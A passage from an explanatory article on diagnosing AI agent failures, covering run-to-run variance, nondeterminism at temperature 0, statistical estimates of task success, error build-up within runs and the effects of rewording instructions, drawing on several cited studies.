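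Conversely, even thousands of runs may not be enough to tell which of two common categories is larger. Pitre and colleagues found that agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction in 62.1% of 3,211 failed runs and agreed too early in 59.6%, a gap of 2.5 points. A run can have both labels, so the gap's margin of error has to be calculated from the shares of runs with only one. It is between 0.5 and 3.1 points, depending on how many runs have both. At the upper end, the order is uncertain. Many of the runs also gave the same questions to different teams of agents, so the 3,211 failures provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

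### Good uses of a small sample

A single clear case can prove that a failure is possible. If an agent deletes files that a user asked it to archive, the developer doesn't need to know the failure rate before requiring confirmation for deletions. Wang similarly argues that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. The case is convincing because a model without the ability would be extremely unlikely to solve the problem.

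Twenty failures can also show very large differences. If 16 had one label and 2 had another, the interval for the larger share would be 58% to 92%. Two equally common labels would produce a split that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. The failures would still need to come from different tasks, since a few faulty instructions could cause all 16 failures if they came from only four tasks.

A split of 9, 6 and 5 is better treated as a source of hypotheses. The team could predict that ambiguity is more common than drift and test that on new failures, which would remove the bias from picking the leading cause after seeing the counts. The test would need about 250 failures, each from a different task. If the team took four failures from each task, and failures from the same task had a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 630 failures from roughly 160 tasks. Until then, "9 of 20 failures" is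 a better description than "45% of failures" because it shows the sample size.

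## Running the same agent again

A developer can check whether a failed run was bad luck by running the same agent on the same task again. If the model, task, prompt and harness stay the same, none of them can explain why one run succeeds and another fails, though they can still explain how often the agent fails.

The runs can still differ in the tokens drawn, in small numerical details and in how the environment (tools, websites, simulated customers) responds. When another company hosts the model, the service can change too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names but couldn't fix the service's software builds, load or routing, so their measurements include any changes in these.

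In one study, six pairings of an agent and a model each ran 52 times on the same task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on the study's accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

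### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which an agent must edit code so that it passes hidden tests. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Most published scores come from a single run per problem. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten such scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. With the median amount of variation, a researcher would need about 9 runs of each agent on the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point one.

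A score averages over 500 problems, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Results on individual problems vary much more, as the figures for five attempts show.

| Agent | Average success | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview can solve more than half of the problems within five attempts, but it succeeds every time on fewer than a sixth of them. Newer models also vary from run to run. In the 20 runs per task that Li and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% but succeeded every time on only 47.5% of tasks, and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded every time on 17.6%.

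Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. The two Django runs that split at token 94 matched for longer than most, since the median for the agent that produced them was token 32 at temperature 0.

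An early difference in tokens doesn't mean the outcome was decided early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so the environment added no variation. Fewer than 5% of the agents' final messages matched word for word, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

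The sequences of tools were much more stable than the arguments (the search terms, dates and other details passed to each tool), with average similarities of 0.87 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical. Agents with stable sequences on a task were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for those with less stable ones. Part of this difference follows from the scoring rule, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it used all the required tools. Variation in the arguments had no clear relationship with success, probably because many differences, such as "Alice" versus "alice", didn't affect the result.

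### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Runs still differ at temperature 0 because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. A language model adds up millions of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the resulting probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is more likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one computer setup, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

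Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the many calculations that a graphics processor runs in parallel, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same processor gives exactly the same result. It attributes the changes to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. The user can't see how busy the server is, so the differences look random.

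To test this, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. After that, 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant calculations, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

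The effect can be large or small. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a small set of competition maths problems, using twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its score was 9 percentage points with the common 16-bit number format and zero with the more precise 32-bit format. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that on a larger set of easier problems, changing only the server's load altered 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5%).

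Batch-invariant serving used to be slow. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It also works with random sampling if the developer fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. The same request with the same seed produces exactly the same text, however busy the server is.

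If a model is guaranteed to repeat its output when given the same seed and input, any difference between two runs with the same seed must come from a tool or something else outside the model. But the guarantee holds only for one combination of model, hardware and software, and customers of a hosted model can't set this up themselves. A fixed seed also doesn't show whether a failure was bad luck, because it repeats the same random draw. The investigator has to try other seeds to find that out.

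### Why temperature 0 is a different agent

Even if the calculations were repeatable, temperature 0 would be a poor test of whether randomness caused a failure, because changing the temperature can also change how often a model succeeds. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. In R2E-Gym, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

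Suppose a developer treats temperature 0 as the agent with its randomness removed and calculates the attributable fraction for DeepSWE-preview. The failure rate rises from 68.6% to 79.6%, so

attributable fraction = (68.6 − 79.6) / 68.6 = −16%

The result suggests that randomness prevented failures on average, but individual runs may still have failed through bad luck. Always picking the top token, as happens at temperature 0, is a different way of choosing actions, and it can lead the agent into the same dead end every time. A failure that persists at temperature 0 may therefore disappear in most runs at the agent's normal temperature.

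The setting didn't even make the scores more stable for any of the six pairings of model and harness, and for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Repeating the run at the agent's normal settings is a better test.

### The three-run sorting error

A team may not be able to tell model weakness from randomness just by checking whether an agent fails a task on every run or only on some. Three runs per task is a common choice, as in the data behind *Capable but Unreliable*, where 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes.

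Three runs are too few for this rule. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing three times in a row and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. If an agent fails all three runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success is 63%. If it fails all ten, the limit is still 26%.

The error always overstates the share of failures caused by model weakness. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, so none of them is impossible for it. After three runs per task, about 51 tasks have failed every time. They account for about 154 of the 240 failed runs, so the team would blame model weakness for 64% of the failures. After ten runs per task, the team would blame it for 13% by the same rule, although neither the agent nor the tasks have changed.

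Real agents have different chances on different tasks. A beta-binomial model allows for this by assuming that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance of success is α/(α + β). When both parameters are below 1, most tasks are either very easy or very hard for the agent. The probability that a randomly chosen task fails in all n runs is

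β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

One can fit such a curve to the results Li and colleagues report for Qwen3.8-27B. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.53, the curve predicts an average success rate of 52% (51.7% measured), with 10% of tasks failing in all 20 runs (10.65% measured) and 12% succeeding in all 20 (10.93% measured). The fitted curve also gives an estimate of what the team would have found with fewer runs.

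| Runs per task | Tasks that fail every time | Share of failed runs blamed on model weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 59% |
| 5 | 22% | 45% |
| 10 | 15% | 31% |
| 20 | 10% | 21% |

Model weakness appears to cause most of the failures with three runs per task, but about a fifth of them with 20. A breakdown based on this rule therefore needs to include the number of runs per task, and breakdowns with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

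### Estimating the chance of success instead

A better approach is to estimate each task's chance of success and avoid sorting tasks into two groups. After n failures in n runs, the beta-binomial estimate of the chance that the next run succeeds is

α / (α + β + n)

After three failures in a row, Qwen3.8-27B has an estimated 14% chance of succeeding on the fourth attempt, but the chance can be much lower for other models. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, without tools. On average, each model got the same result all five times on 79.7% of the problems. Their fitted parameters imply a 5% chance of success after three failures for GPT-4.1 (0.17 and 0.11) and less than 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.05 and 0.08). Three failures are stronger evidence of weakness when the model nearly always gets consistent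 results on other tasks.

Two or three runs per task are enough for a rough fit. Zhou and colleagues used two of the five runs to predict how many problems a model would solve every time, and were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, or 1.5 points with three runs. These predictions were for the same problems, though. When they fitted the curve to half the problems and predicted the other half, the average error was 7.9 points, slightly worse than the 7.7 points from assuming both halves were alike. The curve helps to interpret repeated runs on the tasks a team has tested, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

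A beta distribution also has no separate category for impossible tasks. If a faulty test rejects every answer, the chance of success is exactly zero, but under the fitted curve, the task is only very hard.

### What a mixed outcome leaves open

The other half of the sorting rule, that mixed outcomes mean randomness, is wrong for a different reason. Ambiguous instructions and a weak model can both lower the chance of success without reducing it to zero. Suppose that an agent succeeds only if it reads the instructions correctly and then carries them out correctly:

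chance of success = chance of the right reading × chance of carrying it out

| | Right reading | Carrying it out | Success | Success with clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Both agents succeed in 45% of runs, and in ten runs each will almost certainly both succeed and fail. Clear instructions would prevent 82% of agent A's failures but only 9% of agent B's. The team can't detect this difference by repeating the runs, however many times, if it records only success and failure. It has to read the runs to see which interpretation each one followed, or change the instructions.

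Yagubyan's results are consistent with ambiguity making agents more variable. Argument similarity was 0.52 on four deliberately vague tasks, such as helping a user prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on the other 15 tasks. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the others. Yagubyan concludes that developers should focus more on reducing ambiguity than on switching models. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the vague tasks weren't vague versions of the clear ones. Agents may have varied more on them for other reasons, such as a larger number of acceptable solutions.

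### How much of the variation is between runs

The within-task correlation, which determines how much information repeated runs add, is also a measure of consistency. Its usual name is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

In a beta-binomial model, the ICC is 1/(α + β + 1), which is about 0.48 for Qwen3.8-27B.

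Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC depended on the model and the difficulty of the questions. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an ICC of 0.304, so run-to-run variation made up 70% of the total variation. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629, so the run-to-run share was 37%. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical samples of data three times, and the run-to-run share was between 26% and 46% for three of the models.

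These figures split the variation in results, not the failures. If GPT-4o had the same 6.6% chance of success on every question, its ICC would be zero and all the variation would be between runs. It would still fail 93% of the time and would need unusually good luck to succeed.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This rule can reject a real improvement. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 90% chance on the rest has an ICC of 0.64. If an upgrade raises the 10% chance to 90% and leaves the other tasks unchanged, the ICC falls to zero.

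They also warn that a low ICC can reflect either an uncertain agent or ambiguous tasks. In their experiment, run-to-run variation also included changes in web search results, the grading model's judgements, and timeouts, which they counted as wrong answers, so any of these could lower the ICC too.

### Bias and variance in errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide the errors themselves instead of the outcomes. They ask how far a model's errors are consistent (bias) and how far they change from one attempt to the next (variance):

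error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". For a single test that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so a test that the agent passes 20% of the time has an error-incoherence of 20%. Someone applying the three-run rule would attribute all of the failures on such a test to randomness if even one run passed.

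Over a set of pass-or-fail tasks, this measure is the chance that a failed run would succeed if the developer repeated it once. For the curve fitted to Qwen3.8-27B, it is α/(α + β + 1), or 27%. The sorting rule would have attributed 41% of failures to randomness with three runs per task and 79% with twenty. The 27% doesn't depend on how many runs the team collects, although more runs make the estimate more precise.

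Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They used multiple-choice questions, safety questions and SWE-bench, where they scored each run by which of the task's tests it passed. Errors became more variable as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and sometimes less consistent, on the hardest ones.

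Long reasoning might simply be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers split the samples for each question at the median amount of reasoning, or the median number of actions on SWE-bench. The longer samples had more variable errors even though their average accuracy was similar. Question difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the researchers didn't assign the lengths at random, and an agent that has already made an unusual mistake may take more steps trying to recover.

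On the multiple-choice questions, each sample's prompt also contained a different random set of worked examples, so some of the variance reflects prompt sensitivity. Repeating an identical prompt would have excluded it. A consistently misread instruction or a faulty test would also produce the same error every time, so bias isn't necessarily a sign of model weakness.

Larger reasoning budgets, unlike natural variation in reasoning length, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini worked better, reducing the variance in proportion to the number of answers while leaving the bias unchanged. Agents can't always average several attempts, because some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone.

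## How deviations build up within a run

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but not how each failure developed. People often say that the agent "drifted", which can mean three different things: two runs of the same agent stopped matching token for token, a run departed from the steps that successful runs take, or one error made the next more likely.

Runs of a coding agent on the same task typically start to differ in their tokens within the first 1% of the trajectory, and even an agent that solves a task ten times out of ten will usually write a different text each time. A difference helps to explain a failure only if it changes the chance of success, and many differences don't, such as opening two files in a different order.

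### Departures from the usual tools

*Capable but Unreliable* tests the claim that failed runs depart from the path of successful ones. Its author, Lee, analysed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks that span 32 applications and take about 20 turns of tool use. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three recorded runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Lee compared successful and failed runs within each mixed pair, so the model and the task were the same.

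For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the Jaccard similarity between its own tools and the usual ones:

adherence = number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

In one task, which involves creating a milestone on GitHub, the usual tools are one that fetches structured data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. A run that uses all three plus a web-page reader scores 3/4 = 0.75. A run that uses only the data fetcher and the web-page reader scores 1/4 = 0.25. The order of the calls doesn't matter, and thirty calls to one tool count the same as one.

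In the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). This difference is small. If a run and the usual set share six tools out of ten in total, leaving out one unneeded tool raises adherence from 0.60 to 0.67. In about 40% of the pairs, successful runs were no closer to the usual set than failed ones.

Lee also measured the gap at five points in the run, using 454 pairs and leaving out runs with fewer than four tool calls.

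| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The gap isn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the first half of the run, and is only barely distinguishable at 75%. Lee concludes that agents leave the usual path gradually, and that a single wrong turn near the start doesn't usually decide the outcome. The first tool call didn't predict success either. But the gap hardly grew between 50% and 75% of the run, and more than half of it appeared in the last quarter, so a late separation fits these figures at least as well as a gradual one.

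Lee's other main result was that after a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. Lee calls this self-reinforcing drift.

### Cause or symptom

Lee argues that these differences are causal because the runs within a mixed pair differ only in their random draws, which are generated without regard to which ones will lead to success. This is a reasonable assumption about the draws. But adherence occurs partway through the run and results from both the draws and everything that has happened since, so it is not itself random.

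Suppose an agent misreads a column heading in a spreadsheet at step 3, by chance. When the totals don't add up, it searches other files with tools that successful runs never needed. Adherence falls and the run fails, but the misreading caused both. Restricting the agent to the usual tools would not have prevented the failure, because its final figures would still have been wrong.

Failure can also lower adherence directly. In the GitHub task, agents use one of the usual tools to declare the task finished. A run that gets stuck before that call has a lower adherence score because it is failing, which may partly explain why the gap is largest at the end.

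The clustering of unusual calls has a similar explanation. An agent that opens one web page often opens the next, so a single detour can produce several unusual calls in a row without any of them causing the next. Lee's analysis allows for some runs being more erratic than others throughout, but not for detours within a run. The increase was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). An unusual tool may belong to a different valid solution.

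Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could raise both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would copy a run at the 75% point, steer one copy back towards the usual tools and leave the other alone.

Until someone does this, Lee's estimate of the benefit of intervening rests only on a statistical model. In that model, restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. This assumes that a restarted run would match the adherence of successful runs on the same task, and that raising adherence would cause the higher success rate associated with it. An ordinary restart may not reach that adherence, because the new run can go wrong too. About 49% of all runs in the mixed pairs succeeded. If the restarted runs did no better than that, the gain would be about 4.5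 points.

A monitor also couldn't apply the rule as stated, because nobody knows what fraction of a run is complete until it ends, as Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In Lee's GitHub example, one run succeeded in 6 steps. Another run by the same model matched it for five steps, then made more than 30 further calls before failing. The halfway point was step 3 in the first run and about step 19 in the second.

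### Resampling a text at every token

Researchers can test whether a particular token matters by going back to it, sampling again from that point and checking whether the results change. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for every token in a set of GPT-3.5 answers. They first recorded one answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they took every token with at least a 5% chance of coming next, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model then extracted the final answer from each continuation.

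For each position, they combined the results according to how likely each token was:

chance of an answer = Σ (probability of the token × share of its continuations that give the answer)

For example, a model might choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first leads to the right answer 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the chance of the right answer before the choice is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If the model draws the second token, the chance drops to 20%. A statistical test then checks for positions where the distribution of answers changes abruptly.

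In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely for the first 33 tokens. At token 34, the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some other turning points were much less obvious, such as an opening bracket in a maths solution.

Many answers had no turning point. The test found at least one in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of answers to MMLU (a set of exam questions) and 27% of answers to GSM8k (school maths problems). It found none in a simple coin-flip task. Whether changing a token changes the outcome therefore depends heavily on the task.

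These results come from one old model and 30 questions per task, and the model wrote a single answer without using tools. The method also required about a million tokens of resampling per answer, even though the answers were short.

### When an agent's chances fall

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, apply the same idea to agents, but resample from steps instead of tokens. They took 47 failed runs by a Qwen3.6-27B coding agent on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each run, they rebuilt the computer's state at various steps and let the agent continue with new random draws, about 331 times per run. The share of continuations from a step that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that step.

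On a failed run, this chance starts at the agent's average success rate for the task and ends at zero. If it goes from 60% to 55%, 20%, 10% and finally 0%, the drops are 5, 35, 10 and 10 points, and the largest accounts for 58% of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half the loss, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, so the loss was usually spread over several steps.

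The largest drop in the chance of success tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The action at that step was usually unremarkable. The agent was reading something in 81% of these steps, compared with 75% of all steps. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong class, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

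Lee's finding that successful and failed runs look alike until late doesn't necessarily contradict this. An agent that reads the right file but draws the wrong conclusion is still using a usual tool, so Lee's measure can't detect the mistake. The chance of success can therefore fall sharply well before the agent does anything unusual. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their timings aren't directly comparable.

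Two runs can produce different tokens early on but show no difference in behaviour until much later. They can differ at token 5 and still have the same chance of success. One of them may then adopt a wrong diagnosis a quarter of the way through, and look no different from a successful run until its fix fails a test near the end.

Predicting failure early is therefore difficult. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, one successful and one failed, and measured how often a predictor rated the failed run as riskier. Guessing would score 50%. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, the score was 52% after two turns, 54% after five and 65% after twenty, though fewer than half of the runs lasted that long. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at about 50% for the first twenty turns.

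Predictors can appear much better if researchers compare runs of different tasks. On the Llama runs, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task scored 94.5% without looking at the current run. It could identify hard tasks, but it did no better than chance at predicting which attempt at a task would fail. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the predictor's score on attempts at the same task reached roughly 84% to 93%.

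Agents can also change course for the better. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that research agents often abandon their current line of search, so low confidence early on is a weak predictor of the result. Using confidence at the final step to decide whether to restart worked better than intervening during the run.

Shen and colleagues tested restarts directly, which makes their evidence stronger than Lee's estimate. In 30 of the failed runs, they found a point where starting again looked better than continuing. They restarted each of these runs eight times, using only the steps left in the budget, and 39% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 26% when continuing from the same points. However, finding the restart points had taken hundreds of continuations per run.

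Methods of finding these points that need less compute don't yet work well. Four judge models read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake, but at 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. The resampling method is also imprecise, and in simulations based on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of cases.

### Whether one error leads to another

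An early error can cause later ones in two ways. It may leave something wrong in the agent's files or database, or it may affect the model by being in the text that the model reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the second effect with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. At each turn, it gets a word and has to add that word's number to a running total.

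The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The length of the history had a separate effect, since many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 almost entirely avoided the length effect, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

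By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because they worked out each new turn without referring back to those answers. Past errors therefore do not affect all language models in the same way, and findings from models without reasoning may not apply to newer agents.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures from more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it. This is much weaker evidence, because they searched for descriptions of agents repeating mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

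Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled version on ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could explain much of this gap, since they cause more errors and more failures. The researchers therefore paused runs and inserted either failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house or neutral turns of the same length. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. The table gives the loss in success rate when they inserted the turns a quarter of the way through.

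| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 0.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 5.7 points | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 8.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |

Halfway through the run, the extra loss was between 2.0 and 3.0 points. Errors in the text cause later failures here, but the effect is far smaller than the 33-point gap between runs with no errors and runs full of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the worst runs may have contained many more than three failed actions, but the extra loss didn't grow consistently as the researchers inserted more failed actions.

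The inserted errors had no effect on the simulated house, but real errors often persist outside the text. For example, deleting the record of a mistake doesn't repair a table that the mistake corrupted. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or a mistaken hypothesis as if it were correct, which makes the final output consistent but wrong.

Correcting an error only in an agent's history can make later work less accurate if the error itself remains in place, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original history, the new model filled in 50% of the next few entries correctly. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the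 right value but left the wrong one in place. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66%.

A second experiment varied both the history and the database after an agent had tried to change a record. The figures are success rates on the whole task.

| | Database changed | Database not changed |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 49% | 28% |
| History reports failure | 38% | 45% |

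An error message helped when the action had really failed and hurt when it hadn't, so a failed action in the history can be useful information as well as a distraction. Working out how much an early error contributed to a failure requires considering the text in the history and the state of the environment separately.

### What 0.95²⁰ assumes

A common argument for the importance of drift is that small error rates multiply. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is

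0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a chance of success s, if its accuracy per step is p:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 95% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, so a small improvement per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

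The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration and show that real models don't fit it. Qwen3-32B, for example, was almost perfect on the first turn of the adding task but made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The invented cases below show how much each assumption matters.

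| Assumption about a 20-step task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5% errors at every step, independent and always fatal | 36% |
| The same, but the agent repairs half of its errors in time | 60% |
| Half of runs have no errors, and the other half have 10% per step | 56% |
| An error raises the chance of another at the next step by 22.7 points, but the average stays at 5% | 45% |
| Accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 85% | 12% |

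When one error leads to another but the overall error rate stays the same, the chance of success goes up, because the errors cluster and more runs have none at all. If any error is fatal, the errors that follow it make no difference to the outcome. One error leading to another does harm mainly when the agent could have recovered from the first, and the simple formula does not allow for recovery.

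A 36% success rate is also not evidence that small errors compounded, because an agent that misreads its instructions in 64% of runs and makes no other mistakes would have the same rate.

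## Clarifying or rewording the instructions

A developer can test whether an agent's instructions contributed to a failure by changing them and running the agent again. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning tests for prompt sensitivity. Adding missing information tests whether they were ambiguous or incomplete.

If a developer rewords the earlier request from "clean up the old reports" to "tidy up the old reports", the request is no clearer, so any real difference in results comes from prompt sensitivity. Changing it to "archive the old reports" removes the ambiguity. Many rewrites both change the phrasing and remove ambiguity, and then the developer can't tell which change affected the results.

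### Rewording compared with resampling

When a reworded prompt gets a different answer, the cause may be the new wording or random sampling. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026). They gave four models 402 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings with the same meaning, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7.

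In 11 of the 12 pairings of a model and a question set, two answers differed in correctness more often when the question was worded differently than when the wording was the same. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording, so wording accounted for about three fifths of the variation within a question. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so two answers could hardly ever differ in correctness.

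Some of the rewordings may have accidentally changed the meaning. Language models wrote and checked them, and when people reviewed a sample from TruthfulQA, they disagreed with the check in 2% of cases. That disagreement rate is too low to explain a gap of more than 10 points.

Faghih and colleagues also compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Using different wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A developer who tries several rewordings and finds one that works therefore hasn't shown that the original was unclear, because varying the wording can make at least one success more likely even if no wording is clearer than the others.

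These were single questions, whereas random sampling has many more chances to change the result in an agent's long run. The main part of the study did include tool calls, at temperature 0. For the median model, success depended on the wording in 23.5% of those tasks, but there was no comparison with resampling.

### What a successful clarification shows

If an agent succeeds after a developer adds information to its instructions, the original instructions weren't necessarily ambiguous. For example, a coding agent might fail to fix a crash and then succeed once the developer names the file that contains the bug. The original request was clear, but the developer did part of the agent's work by finding the file.

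The invented results below show how a developer could distinguish these cases for the reports that the user wanted to archive.

| Instructions | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Original plus an irrelevant sentence | 71 |
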